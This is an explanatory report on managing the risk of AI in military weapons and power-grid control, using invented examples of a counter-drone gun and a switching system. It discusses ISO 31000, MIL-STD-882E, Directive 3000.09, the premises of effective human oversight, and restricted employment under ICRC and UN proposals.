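# Human control and reduced autonomy as ways to treat the risk of AI in military systems and critical infrastructure

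## The three options and the assumption behind human control

Armed forces and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, waterworks and railways, use artificial intelligence to identify objects, warn of faults, and propose or carry out actions. Some of these systems can do serious harm when they are wrong. Before such a system goes into service, somebody has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compare that with what the organisation will tolerate. If the risk is too high, the people responsible have three main options short of abandoning the system: accept the risk anyway, restrict where and when the system operates, or return some of its decisions to a person.

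Two invented examples illustrate the choice. The first is a gun that protects an air base against small drones. Radar and cameras track everything that flies nearby, and an AI classifier labels each object as a drone, a bird or a crewed aircraft. The gun fires at anything labelled "drone" unless an operator stops it. The base is a few kilometres from a civil airfield, so light aircraft and the occasional ambulance helicopter pass within range. In tests, the classifier now and then labelled a light aircraft as a drone when the aircraft was flying low and head-on to the camera.

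The other example is the control room of a regional power grid, where dispatchers remotely open and close circuit breakers to route power around faults and overloaded lines. An AI system reads grid measurements and proposes a sequence of switching actions. The breakers operate once a dispatcher approves the sequence. Most proposals are sound, but in trials a few would have overloaded a neighbouring line, and one would have put voltage on a line where a repair crew was working, because the crew's report had never reached the database the system reads.

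### From finding a risk to treating it

The most general account of how to handle such findings is the International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000. It offers guidelines for any kind of organisation and any kind of risk, and nobody can be certified as complying with them. The 2018 edition is still current, although a third is at the committee draft stage. The definitions below come from the companion vocabulary, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022).

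Four steps of the process matter here. Risk identification means finding and describing what could go wrong, such as the gun firing at a light aircraft. Risk analysis means working out the level of that risk from its consequences and their likelihood. An analyst would ask how many light aircraft come within range in a year, how often the classifier would mislabel one, and how often a burst would hit. Risk evaluation means comparing the result with risk criteria to determine whether the risk is acceptable or tolerable. An organisation may derive these criteria from laws, standards and its own policies. Many organisations make the comparison with a table of severity against likelihood, and have rules on who may sign off the risks in each cell. Finally, risk treatment means modifying the risk.

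ISO's list of possible treatments has seven entries. An organisation can avoid a risk by not starting or not continuing the activity, take more of it in pursuit of an opportunity, remove its source, change its likelihood, change its consequences, share it with another party through a contract or insurance, or retain it by informed decision. The three options of this report are a selection from that list, and in the two examples they look like this:

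| | Counter-drone gun | Grid switching system |
|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptance | The commander puts the gun into service as delivered and signs for the risk to light aircraft. | The grid company uses the system as delivered and signs for the risk of a bad switching sequence. |
| Restricted employment | The gun works only in the sector facing away from the airfield, or only while the airfield is closed. | The system makes proposals for some substations only, and makes none while crews are out on the lines. |
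| Reduced autonomy | The gun tracks and labels objects; an operator decides on each shot. | The system shows overloads; the dispatcher draws up the switching sequence. |

Acceptance corresponds to the last entry on ISO's list, retaining the risk by informed decision. Restricted employment mostly changes likelihood and consequences, since a gun that cannot turn towards the airfield encounters fewer light aircraft. For the airspace it excludes, it amounts to avoidance. Reduced autonomy is harder to classify because it replaces one source of risk with another. The gun no longer fires directly on the classifier's label, but the person who now decides may misjudge the same object. This matches a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text that treatment can create new risks or modify existing ones.

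Insurance would pay for a damaged aircraft but wouldn't prevent the shot, so sharing the risk plays little part from here on. Full avoidance, which means leaving the gun in its crate, remains an option throughout, but it does nothing to stop the drones.

The options can also be combined. The commander can confine the gun to one sector and require an operator's approval for each shot. Some risk remains after any combination of treatments, and somebody has to accept this residual risk, so acceptance is both an option in its own right and the last step of the other two. The residual risk may include risks that nobody has identified, so the person who accepts it may not know everything they are accepting. It can also change over time. ASSP's *Three Steps to Treating Your Organizational Risks* (2019), a guide to ISO 31000 from the American Society of Safety Professionals, warns that a treatment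 may not work as designed and can lose effectiveness over time without monitoring and maintenance. If a flying school opens at the airfield next year, the risk will differ from the one the commander accepted.

### Control before use and oversight during it

Human control is different from human oversight, though people often use the terms interchangeably, and the difference matters for the choice between the options. Human control covers all the ways in which people determine what a system does, including limits they set before anyone switches it on. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, builds on a NATO research group's working description, in which humans can make informed choices early enough to influence an AI system, either to bring about a desired effect or to prevent an undesired one. A choice made a month earlier can meet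 that description. For example, if an engineer has fitted a mechanical stop that keeps the gun's barrel from pointing at the approach path, a human is controlling the gun even when nobody is in the cabin.

Human oversight is the part of control that people exercise while the system is running, by monitoring, approving, correcting or stopping it. Reduced autonomy relies on oversight, while restricted employment relies mainly on control in advance, though somebody must still make sure the limits hold. Boardman and McNeish conclude that when enemy radio jamming or a shortage of supervisors makes oversight impossible, control in advance may be the only kind left. They add that this puts a heavier burden on planners, who must anticipate the legal and moral contingencies.

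A system with a *human in the loop* waits for a person's approval before it acts, while one with a *human on the loop* acts unless a person stops it. The gun as delivered has a human on the loop, and the grid system has a human in the loop. The difference matters when the person does nothing, whether from distraction, doubt or a failed screen. A gun that needs approval then lets a real drone through, while a gun that fires unless stopped will fire at a light aircraft mislabelled as a drone. Which default is safer depends on which error is worse and how often each would occur. The same is true in the control room, where failing to relieve an overload can also cause a blackout.

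Boardman and McNeish warn that the picture of a loop, though clear, oversimplifies a complicated set of relationships. It focuses on one operator at one moment and leaves out the people who wrote the requirements, chose the training data and drew up the rules of engagement. It is still useful as long as it refers to one function at a time, such as firing the gun or opening a breaker. The section on reduced autonomy covers how finely those functions can be divided.

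### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The debate about military AI has developed around autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. The human-factors researcher Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that a weapon is still autonomous if an operator can override it, since the Department's definition expressly includes weapons under an operator's supervision. The counter-drone gun, as delivered, is therefore an autonomous weapon even with an operator in the cabin, because it can select targets by itself.

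It would be one even without AI. Schraagen's examples are Phalanx and Goalkeeper, naval guns from the 1970s for last-ditch defence against incoming threats. Once a sailor activates them, they search for, track and destroy anything that matches a preset profile of speed and angle of approach, including friendly objects. The counter-drone gun uses a more sophisticated profile, but near an airfield it would also fire at friendly aircraft that matched it.

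A decision-support system gives information or recommendations to a person, who formally decides. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), militaries have used such systems since the 1970s, at first with hand-built decision trees and now increasingly with models trained on data. These systems can merge sensor feeds into one picture, or generate and rank courses of action. The grid system is a civilian example that ranks switching sequences, where a military system might rank targets.

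Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, write that the two kinds of system differ mainly in how directly an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. With decision support, a person must first believe the false output and then act on it. They infer that measures against the risk must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output.

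That indirect path may be a safety feature, but a decision-support system also selects and arranges what the person sees. In Blanchard and Bruun's example, a system that ranks potential targets influences which ones the user looks at. The person who is supposed to check the system then depends on it for much of the evidence.

A single piece of equipment can also fall into either category. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages independently of the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine which category a system belongs to. The reduced-autonomy option is to switch the counter-drone gun to its less autonomous mode, which would likewise change its category.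 Wood and colleagues similarly think that permissibility usually depends far more on the context and limits of use than on the system alone. A general judgement about "AI in air defence" would therefore be of little use to the base commander, who has to decide about a specific gun and mode beside a specific airfield.

### What human oversight takes for granted

Moving the gun's operator from on the loop to in it, or keeping the dispatcher's approval in the grid, lowers the risk only if the person stops the machine when it is wrong. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

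1. The person notices the machine's error.
2. The person notices it in time to prevent the harm.
3. The person has the authority and the means to act.
4. The person acts rightly more often than wrongly.

The argument fails if any one of these four assumptions is false. For example, a faster stop button does not help an operator who has not seen the error, and an operator with an excellent view still cannot stop a shot that has already been fired.

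**Noticing** an error requires evidence that does not come from the faulty part of the machine. An operator with a sharp camera picture can see that the supposed drone has a cockpit, but a red symbol on a map only repeats the classifier's conclusion. In the control room, the dispatcher will not find the repair crew on a screen that uses the same incomplete database as the AI system, but would learn about the crew if they telephoned.

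**Time** is shortest for the gun. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers the last 1,500 metres to the base in 50 seconds, and the operator has only the time left after detection, labelling and aiming. Boardman and McNeish cite point defence weapons, such as this gun, as a case where the necessary response may be too fast for live supervision. A dispatcher often has minutes to deal with an overloaded power line, which is better than the gun operator's position unless six lines are overloaded at once.

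**Authority and means** include a working link to the gun and permission to hold fire without first calling a superior. For the dispatcher, they include some other way to relieve the line, because someone who may reject a proposal but has no alternative to it does not have a full choice.

The **fourth premise**, that overseers intervene rightly more often than wrongly, is the easiest to forget because people naturally imagine the overseer only in cases where the machine has failed. The overseer can also override the machine when it is right. If the classifier is right nearly every time, the operator has many more opportunities to overrule a correct decision, for example by mistaking a real drone for a model aircraft and holding fire, than to correct a wrong one. Counting right and wrong interventions is also a rough standard, since preventing a shot at a light aircraft may or may not be worth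 several missed drones, depending on what the drones carry. How often overseers get it right is an empirical question.

The premises match fairly well with six dimensions of human control that an earlier NATO team drew up and Boardman and McNeish reproduce. Understanding the situation, understanding the system and being able to predict its behaviour support the first premise. Having time to intervene corresponds to the second, and freedom of choice and the ability to change what the system does correspond to the third. The six dimensions put a person in a position to choose well, but none of them secures the fourth premise, because a person can have all six and still choose badly.

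Human control is nominal when a person formally approves the machine's actions but lacks the time, information or authority to do otherwise. Boardman and McNeish connect this with the "moral crumple zone", a person whose main function in the system is to absorb the blame. In ISO's terms, an overseer is a control, meaning a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and ISO notes that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. An analyst who writes "operator approves each shot" and lowers the likelihood of an accident accordingly has assumed all four premises, perhaps without checking any of them. If the operator's control is only nominal, the assessment understates the residual risk that the commander then accepts.

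Human control is not only meant to catch errors. Boardman and McNeish cite legal compliance and ethical acceptability among the usual reasons for it, along with safety and efficiency, and a state may insist on a human decision to use force even if it prevents no accidents. This limits what the four premises can settle. The first three still apply when the purpose is accountability, because a person who could not have known, or could not have acted, is a poor candidate for responsibility. Only the fourth is unnecessary, since people can be answerable for decisions that they get wrong. The commander may therefore have good reason to put an operator at the fire button for accountability, but that alone does not justify a lower estimate of the risk to the light aircraft.

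## Risk acceptance: who may accept what, and on what evidence

Under American military rules, writing "operator approves each shot" into the risk assessment for the counter-drone gun can change which official signs for the risk and how closely engineers must examine the software beforehand. Most of these rules are in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists an amended version from September 2023 as the current edition. The tables and wording here are from the 2012 edition.

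### Severity, probability and the matrix

MIL-STD-882E treats risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability, and it divides severity into four categories. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Examples are a burst of fire into a light aircraft and voltage on a line where a repair crew is working. Critical mishaps include permanent partial disabilities and injuries that may put three or more people in hospital. Marginal mishaps cause someone to miss at least a day of work, and Negligible ones cause less lost work than that.

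Probability runs from Frequent down to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. The Department prefers representative data on how often a hazard has led to harm. Where no such data exist, analysts go by verbal descriptions: an Occasional mishap is likely to happen at some time in the life of one item, while a Remote one is unlikely but possible. A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. No amount of doctrine, training or warning can move a mishap to that level. The two scales together give the risk level:

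| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The first column, which covers hazards that could kill someone, matters most for the gun. The risk level there never falls below Medium, however unlikely a death is, unless engineers eliminate the hazard. An analyst who thinks the gun on its own would probably hit a light aircraft at some time in its life, but trusts the operator to prevent most such shots, might well move the mishap from Occasional to Remote, which lowers the level from High to Serious.

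The move changes who must accept the risk. MIL-STD-882E defers to the Pentagon's acquisition instructions on who that is. Under these, the programme manager, who runs the development and purchase of a system, accepts Low and Medium risks. The programme executive officer, who ranks above the programme manager, accepts Serious risks, and the service's top acquisition official accepts High risks. Before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, a representative of the future users with the same rank as the person accepting it must formally agree.

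The base commander is not on this list. Acquisition officials accept the risk built into the equipment, usually long before a particular base receives it, and they may have assumed the gun would be used in a desert, so a single acceptance may not be enough. The Department of Defense expects some systems to need several over their lives, and it requires a new one whenever accident reports or experience in use show that a risk is higher than previously thought. Somebody still has to recognise that having a civil airfield a few kilometres away raises the risk above the level that was accepted.

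### Where an operator ranks among safety measures

Before anyone accepts a risk, the programme should reduce it, and the Department ranks the means of doing so in decreasing order of effectiveness:

1. Choose a design or material that eliminates the hazard.
2. Change the design so that a mishap is less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered features or devices that interrupt the mishap as it develops.
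4. Add warning devices that alert people to the danger.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on the fifth entry alone.

An operator who approves each shot doesn't fit neatly into any one of these. The electronic lock that keeps the gun from firing without approval is an engineered feature, but the operator's ability to tell a light aircraft from a drone comes from training and procedures, which are at the bottom of the list. The lock guarantees only that somebody presses a button before the gun fires. Whether they press it at the right moments depends on the training and procedures, so a programme that reports the approval step as an engineered feature treats the whole step as if it were as reliable as the lock.

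Measures within one of the three options can also rank far apart. A mechanical stop that limits where the barrel can point and a written order not to fire towards the airfield both restrict the gun's employment. They are at opposite ends of the list because the stop is a change to the equipment and the order is a procedure.

### How an operator changes the software category

Software gets separate treatment because the matrix works badly for it. The Department of Defense concedes that estimating the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" and that historical data cannot supply the figure, since most software is specific to one application. In place of probability, MIL-STD-882E uses the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. The more control it has and the worse the possible mishap, the more work the programme must do on it. Where a failure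 could kill someone, the minimum is as follows:

| Software control category | Role of the software | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention to prevent the mishap | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene | The same as for category 1 |
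| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups for each hazard | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and gives no safety information | None |

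As delivered, the gun fires unless the operator stops it. If the operator never has time to do so, the gun's software belongs in category 1. The supplier may argue that there is enough time and an independent way to stop the gun, which would put the software in category 2. Both categories require the same work here because the mishap is Catastrophic.

The programme now adds the approval step. The software issues a firing command and the operator completes it, which seems to fit category 3. The programme must still do the in-depth testing, but it no longer has to analyse the code, even though nobody may have measured how well the operator performs.

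Category 3, however, applies only if there are redundant sources of safety information and independent mechanisms that can respond in the time available. An operator with a separate camera picture and half a minute to look at it might meet these conditions. One who sees only the classifier's red symbol does not, because the symbol is not an independent source. That operator has only nominal control, so the gun belongs in category 2 at best, and the code analysis that the programme skipped was compulsory.

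If a programme leaves out any of the work required for the highest class of software, it must record the software's contribution to the overall risk as High. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or to prepare a formal acceptance of a High risk. If the software is recorded in the wrong category, the manager does neither. The same mistake is possible in the power-grid control room, where the dispatcher's approval also looks like category 3 although the dispatcher and the AI system rely on the same database, which omits the repair crew.

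How much safety is lost by omitting the code analysis depends on the code. A line-by-line examination can find real errors in the conventional program that aims and fires the gun. But a trained classifier's behaviour comes mostly from numerical weights learned from examples, so reading the program that runs them reveals little about which aircraft it will mislabel. Examining the training data would be more useful, but the 2012 tables have no entry for it. USD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, lists a working group chartered in September 2021 to update the standard.

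### Directive 3000.09: judgment, review and exceptions

Autonomous weapons must meet a second set of rules, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). Under the directive, designers must leave the people who command or operate a weapon "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, but the glossary does not define the phrase. It does not require a person to approve each shot, and a commander who decides where, when and against what to activate the weapon has already exercised some judgment. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, which makes the rule flexible but also hard to violate.

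The more concrete duties concern evidence. Testing must be realistic and include adversaries who adapt. A weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask the operator for input. Operators need controls they can easily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These duties support the first three premises of human oversight: that people notice the error, have time to act, and are able to act. Training and tests of the controls are relevant to the fourth, that people intervene rightly more often than wrongly, but the directive sets no minimum rate of correct intervention.

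Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, before formal development and again before entering service. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second. Among other things, the reviewers check that the weapon's design and the plan for its use account for risks to non-targets. In the second review, they also verify that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's environment, data and use.

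The three officials would probably never review the counter-drone gun. The Department exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation against time-critical or saturation attacks, as long as the intended targets are materiel (equipment, not people). The gun meets that condition because it is intended to engage drones, even though it might mistakenly engage a light aircraft with people aboard. If the programme adds an approval step, the gun becomes a semi-autonomous weapon, which is also exempt provided that it keeps no autonomous mode. The officials would therefore review neither version, although the choice between the two may determine whether a pilot survives.

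Several reasons support the exemption. Guns of this kind have defended ships for decades, the threat leaves little time to respond, and leaving a base undefended also gets people killed. The gun must still pass its tests, a legal review and the ordinary safety process. To qualify for the exemption as operator-supervised, it must also be designed so that the operator can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. If the burst reaches the aircraft before anyone can press the stop button, the gun does not meet this definition and loses the exemption. A timed trial with real operators could show whether they can stop it in time. The Department wants programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, and the trial result would be obvious evidence to include.

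In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers only the review and its requirements, so the testing rules elsewhere in the directive still apply.

The directive also addresses acceptable risk in its definition of a failure. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives." The directive rightly adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, since a weapon could achieve that by never firing and would then be a poor defence. But the definition gives no number for "acceptable," and it weighs the mission against the people whom the weapon might hit by mistake.

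These rules may soon change, or may have changed already. In early June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. That deadline fell in early September, so anyone who applies the 2023 text should first check whether it has been replaced. The definitions are likely to be revised, which would matter because the exemptions depend on them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, says people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours an update over a complete rewrite. A Senate committee has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported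 in July, but they do not bind the Pentagon unless they become law.

### The 2026 audit of Pentagon AI projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the Pentagon's Responsible AI policy, on 14 October 2026. The policy includes six tenets from a 2021 memo. It is separate from the safety standard and the weapons directive but covers several of the same subjects, such as testing and monitoring. Pentagon officials told the auditors that the department had 378 uses of AI as of February.

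GAO surveyed officials on ten projects, including systems for target recognition, surveillance and tactical decisions. Six of the ten respondents said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a story from the American broadcaster NPR. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports more strongly that none of these four projects' requirements matched the tenets. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

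The three "don't know" answers are more troubling than the six reports of known risks. Whoever accepts a residual risk relies on someone to notice when it grows, and a project that cannot say who that is has no way to reopen the decision. Known risks are less worrying because a safety process is meant to find them, and a team that reports none may not have looked hard. Still, ten selected projects cannot represent all 378, the officials supplied the answers themselves, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also told NPR that the tenets are a memo and not a binding instruction.

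The staffing figures are better supported. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that the office that supports the policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's implementation plan were incomplete in April. A council for discussing problems across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both but had carried out neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR.

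Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has defended tolerating such gaps, arguing in a January speech quoted by KJZZ that the national-security risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment." *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November he also told officials to record delays to counter-drone requests as a "risk of inaction." Delay does carry a risk, and for a base under drone attack it may be the larger one. But in the January speech Hegseth was weighing all military AI at once, whereas a signatory under MIL-STD-882E has to weigh one hazard of one system.

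### Tolerable risk in Britain and in infrastructure

British safety law puts a heavier burden on whoever wants to accept a risk. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The courts take this to mean that an employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Engineers call this standard "as low as reasonably practicable," or ALARP, and the Ministry of Defence applies it to military equipment. If a mechanical stop for the gun cost a few thousand pounds and would keep most light aircraft out of danger, a British official could not accept the risk without it unless they showed why the stop was out of proportion, for instance because drones usually arrive from the side it blocks. The Ministry has also issued a directive on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence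 in Defence*. The UK government's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) refers to it.

In industry the usual starting point is IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems. It defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. A company first estimates the risk without protection and then works out how much its protective measures must reduce it. Suppose that dangerous switching sequences would kill a line worker once in ten years if nobody checked them, and that the grid company tolerates one such death in 10,000 years. The checks may then miss at most one in every 1,000 dangerous sequences. If the dispatcher's approval is the only check, the company is claiming that dispatchers catch at least 999 of every 1,000. The advantage of the method is that it makes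 the company state this claim explicitly, which it probably wouldn't do otherwise.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, but it does cover AI safety components in the supply of electricity, water and gas. The switching system may be one, since its failure can endanger people. Article 9 requires the provider to judge the residual risk acceptable and puts design changes ahead of warnings and training, much like the American ranking. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without weighing other evidence. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The EU has postponed these duties for infrastructure until 2 December 2027.

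### Whether a signature makes a risk acceptable

The Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without additional mitigation. This definition is less circular than it looks, because no calculation can settle how many stopped drones would justify the loss of one light aircraft. A person has to decide, and it helps to know in advance who that is. The official's signed acceptance also comes with a file that lists the hazards, the measures against them and the evidence that the measures work, so investigators can find out after an accident what the official knew.

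The weak point is the estimate in the file. Suppose the supplier retrains the gun's classifier after the failed tests, and it then labels 300 passing light aircraft correctly in a row. With the usual 95% confidence, this result rules out only error rates above roughly 1%, because a classifier with a true error rate of 1% per pass would still have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of labelling all 300 correctly. In general, *n* trials without an error put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate at that confidence level.

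At the base, 200 light aircraft might pass within range each year, or 2,000 over the gun's ten years of service. If one mislabelled aircraft in ten is hit, because the operator stops some shots and others miss, then with an error rate of one in a hundred the gun would hit about two aircraft in that time, which makes the risk High. With an error rate of one in a million, the expected number is 0.0002, so the mishap is Remote and the risk Serious. The 300 passes are compatible with both error rates. To bring the upper limit on the error rate down to one in a million, the supplier would need about three million passes without an error, all similar to those at the base. Another round of retraining would produce a different classifier and put the old results in doubt.

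When probabilities are missing, the Department instead assigns software to categories, each with prescribed work. That work gives more confidence in the software, but it does not measure how often the software will be wrong. Some safety engineers are stricter and set the probability of a software failure to one unless an analysis supports a lower figure. For the gun, that means assuming that the classifier mislabels every light aircraft. The estimate then depends on the operator and the other safeguards, so the analyst needs evidence about how often operators catch such errors. That evidence may be as scarce as the evidence about the classifier.

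Officials have always accepted risk under uncertainty, and refusing to sign also carries risk. That justifies signing for a range of possible risks if the file states the range, but not choosing the convenient end of the range and writing "Remote."

When a weapon enters service, a representative of its users must agree to any Serious or High risk. Those users are the people the gun protects. Pilots at the civil airfield also bear much of the risk, but the procedure gives nobody the job of agreeing on their behalf. The official who signs may well consider the pilots, but is under pressure from people who want the gun by next month.

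A stricter practice would fit within the existing rules. If the evidence is compatible with both a Serious and a High risk, the file should go to the official who may accept a High one. The acceptance should also list the conditions under which it lapses. Directive 3000.09 provides a model, since it requires a new senior review of an autonomous weapon that has already passed one if the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. For the gun, the list could include a retrained classifier, a new runway at the airfield, and a trial in which the operators miss more light aircraft than was assumed in the file.

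## Restricted employment: limits on place, time, task and target

Restricted employment limits where, when, against what and in which conditions people use a system, without changing its functions. For example, an official may lack the evidence to accept the risk of using the counter-drone gun near an airfield, but have enough to let it fire only in the sector facing away from the airfield. Within that sector, the gun still fires unless the operator stops it, whereas reduced autonomy would change that default.

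### Kinds of limit and ways to enforce them

A limit can concern much more than a line on a map. The examples below are as invented as the two systems:

| Limit on | Counter-drone gun | Grid switching system |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Only the sector facing away from the airfield | Only named substations |
| Duration | One hour, after which somebody must switch the gun on again | Only a three-month trial period |
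| Target or task | Only objects less than two metres across | Only lines that are already live |
| Scale | At most five engagements per activation | At most three breakers per sequence |
| Presence of people | Only while the airfield is closed | Only while no crews are out on the lines |
| Weather | Not in fog or heavy rain | Not during storms, when unusual faults coincide |
| Communications | Not if the link to the airfield's radar is down | Not if grid measurements are more than ten seconds old |

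An order is the easiest way to enforce a limit because a commander can issue one today, but every shift has to know it and obey it. A limit in the interface is built into the control software, which might prevent the operator from opening the blocked sector. It doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it does depend on correct settings and correct data about where the gun is pointing. Hardware outside the AI, such as the mechanical stop on the barrel or a timer that cuts power to the firing circuit, works regardless of the classifier's output. It protects the pilots best because it is the hardest to change, but this also makes it the most inconvenient for the base when the threat moves.

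Hardware is well suited to enforcing limits on area, duration and number of shots, because a simple device can measure angles, time seconds and count rounds. Limits on targets are harder to enforce. A rule such as "fire only at drones" does not make the gun safer, because the classifier already applies that rule and sometimes gets it wrong. A limit on targets lowers the risk only if something other than the classifier checks it, such as a separate sensor that measures the object's size.

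Limits that depend on where people are need information from outside the system. If the software that suspends the grid system's proposals looks for repair crews in the same incomplete database that the system uses, the limit fails when a crew is missing from it, which is the case the limit was meant to cover. A padlock on an open disconnect switch does not depend on the database. The task limit in the table doesn't either, because a system that may switch only live lines cannot put voltage on a dead one, whether or not anybody reported the crew.

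### Ship defence and the Red Cross proposals

Armed forces are already fairly restrained in how they use autonomous weapons, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross. They typically use these weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who can intervene in real time. Mines are the exception, because armies used them with far fewer limits, and the harm to civilians led states to ban or restrict them by treaty.

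Close-in ship guns such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper are the long-standing example of a bounded autonomous weapon. They engage incoming threats within a short distance of one ship, usually at sea, and the crew can cancel or suspend an attack. The exemption for base-defence guns in Directive 3000.09 rests on similar limits. But the ship gun is a weaker precedent for the air base than it seems. An anti-ship missile flies several times as fast as a light aircraft, so a speed threshold is largely enough to tell them apart. Small drones and light aircraft can fly at similar speeds, so the base needs a camera and a classifier. Unlike a ship, which can sail away from a busy coast, the base also has to stay beside its airfield.

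The ICRC's legal case for limits starts from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose or know in advance the individual target or the exact time and place of the strike. The laws of war still require a person to judge that the attack is lawful, so before switching the weapon on, the user must judge every strike it might make across the whole area and period in which it is active. That is feasible only if the list of possible strikes is short. A gun that runs for one hour after the airfield has closed might encounter only drones, birds and the ambulance helicopter, while one that runs all summer would also encounter student pilots, gliders and visiting aircraft of types that nobody at the base has seen before.

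On this basis, the ICRC proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. The treaty would limit all other autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, area and scale, and would allow them only in situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. They would also need human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation or, where necessary, a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon.

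The ICRC would limit targets to "military objectives by nature," such as tanks and warships. Other objects are lawful targets only while the enemy uses them for military purposes. A civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, and a weapon that recognises buses by their shape cannot distinguish the two uses. The distinction works well for submarines but less well for small drones, because a shop-bought quadcopter looks much the same whether it carries a grenade or a photographer's camera.

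The limit on the presence of civilians would affect the air base most. Applied strictly, it would keep the gun switched off whenever light aircraft might come within range, which may well be most of the day. The commander would need another defence for those hours or have to accept the risk from drones.

### What the United Nations has agreed so far

States have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that works by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has drafted a softer version of such limits. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December, provides that states "should" limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. They should also ensure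 that it cannot significantly alter its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning while in use.

The December draft would also have limited the weapons' targets to "military objects," which the ICRC understood to mean military objectives by nature. This limit had been removed by July 2026. In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked the group to restore it and to add a ban on weapons that people trigger by their presence. The ICRC still considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, and particularly wanted to keep the practical measures for human judgement and control and the requirement for tests in realistic and varied environments.

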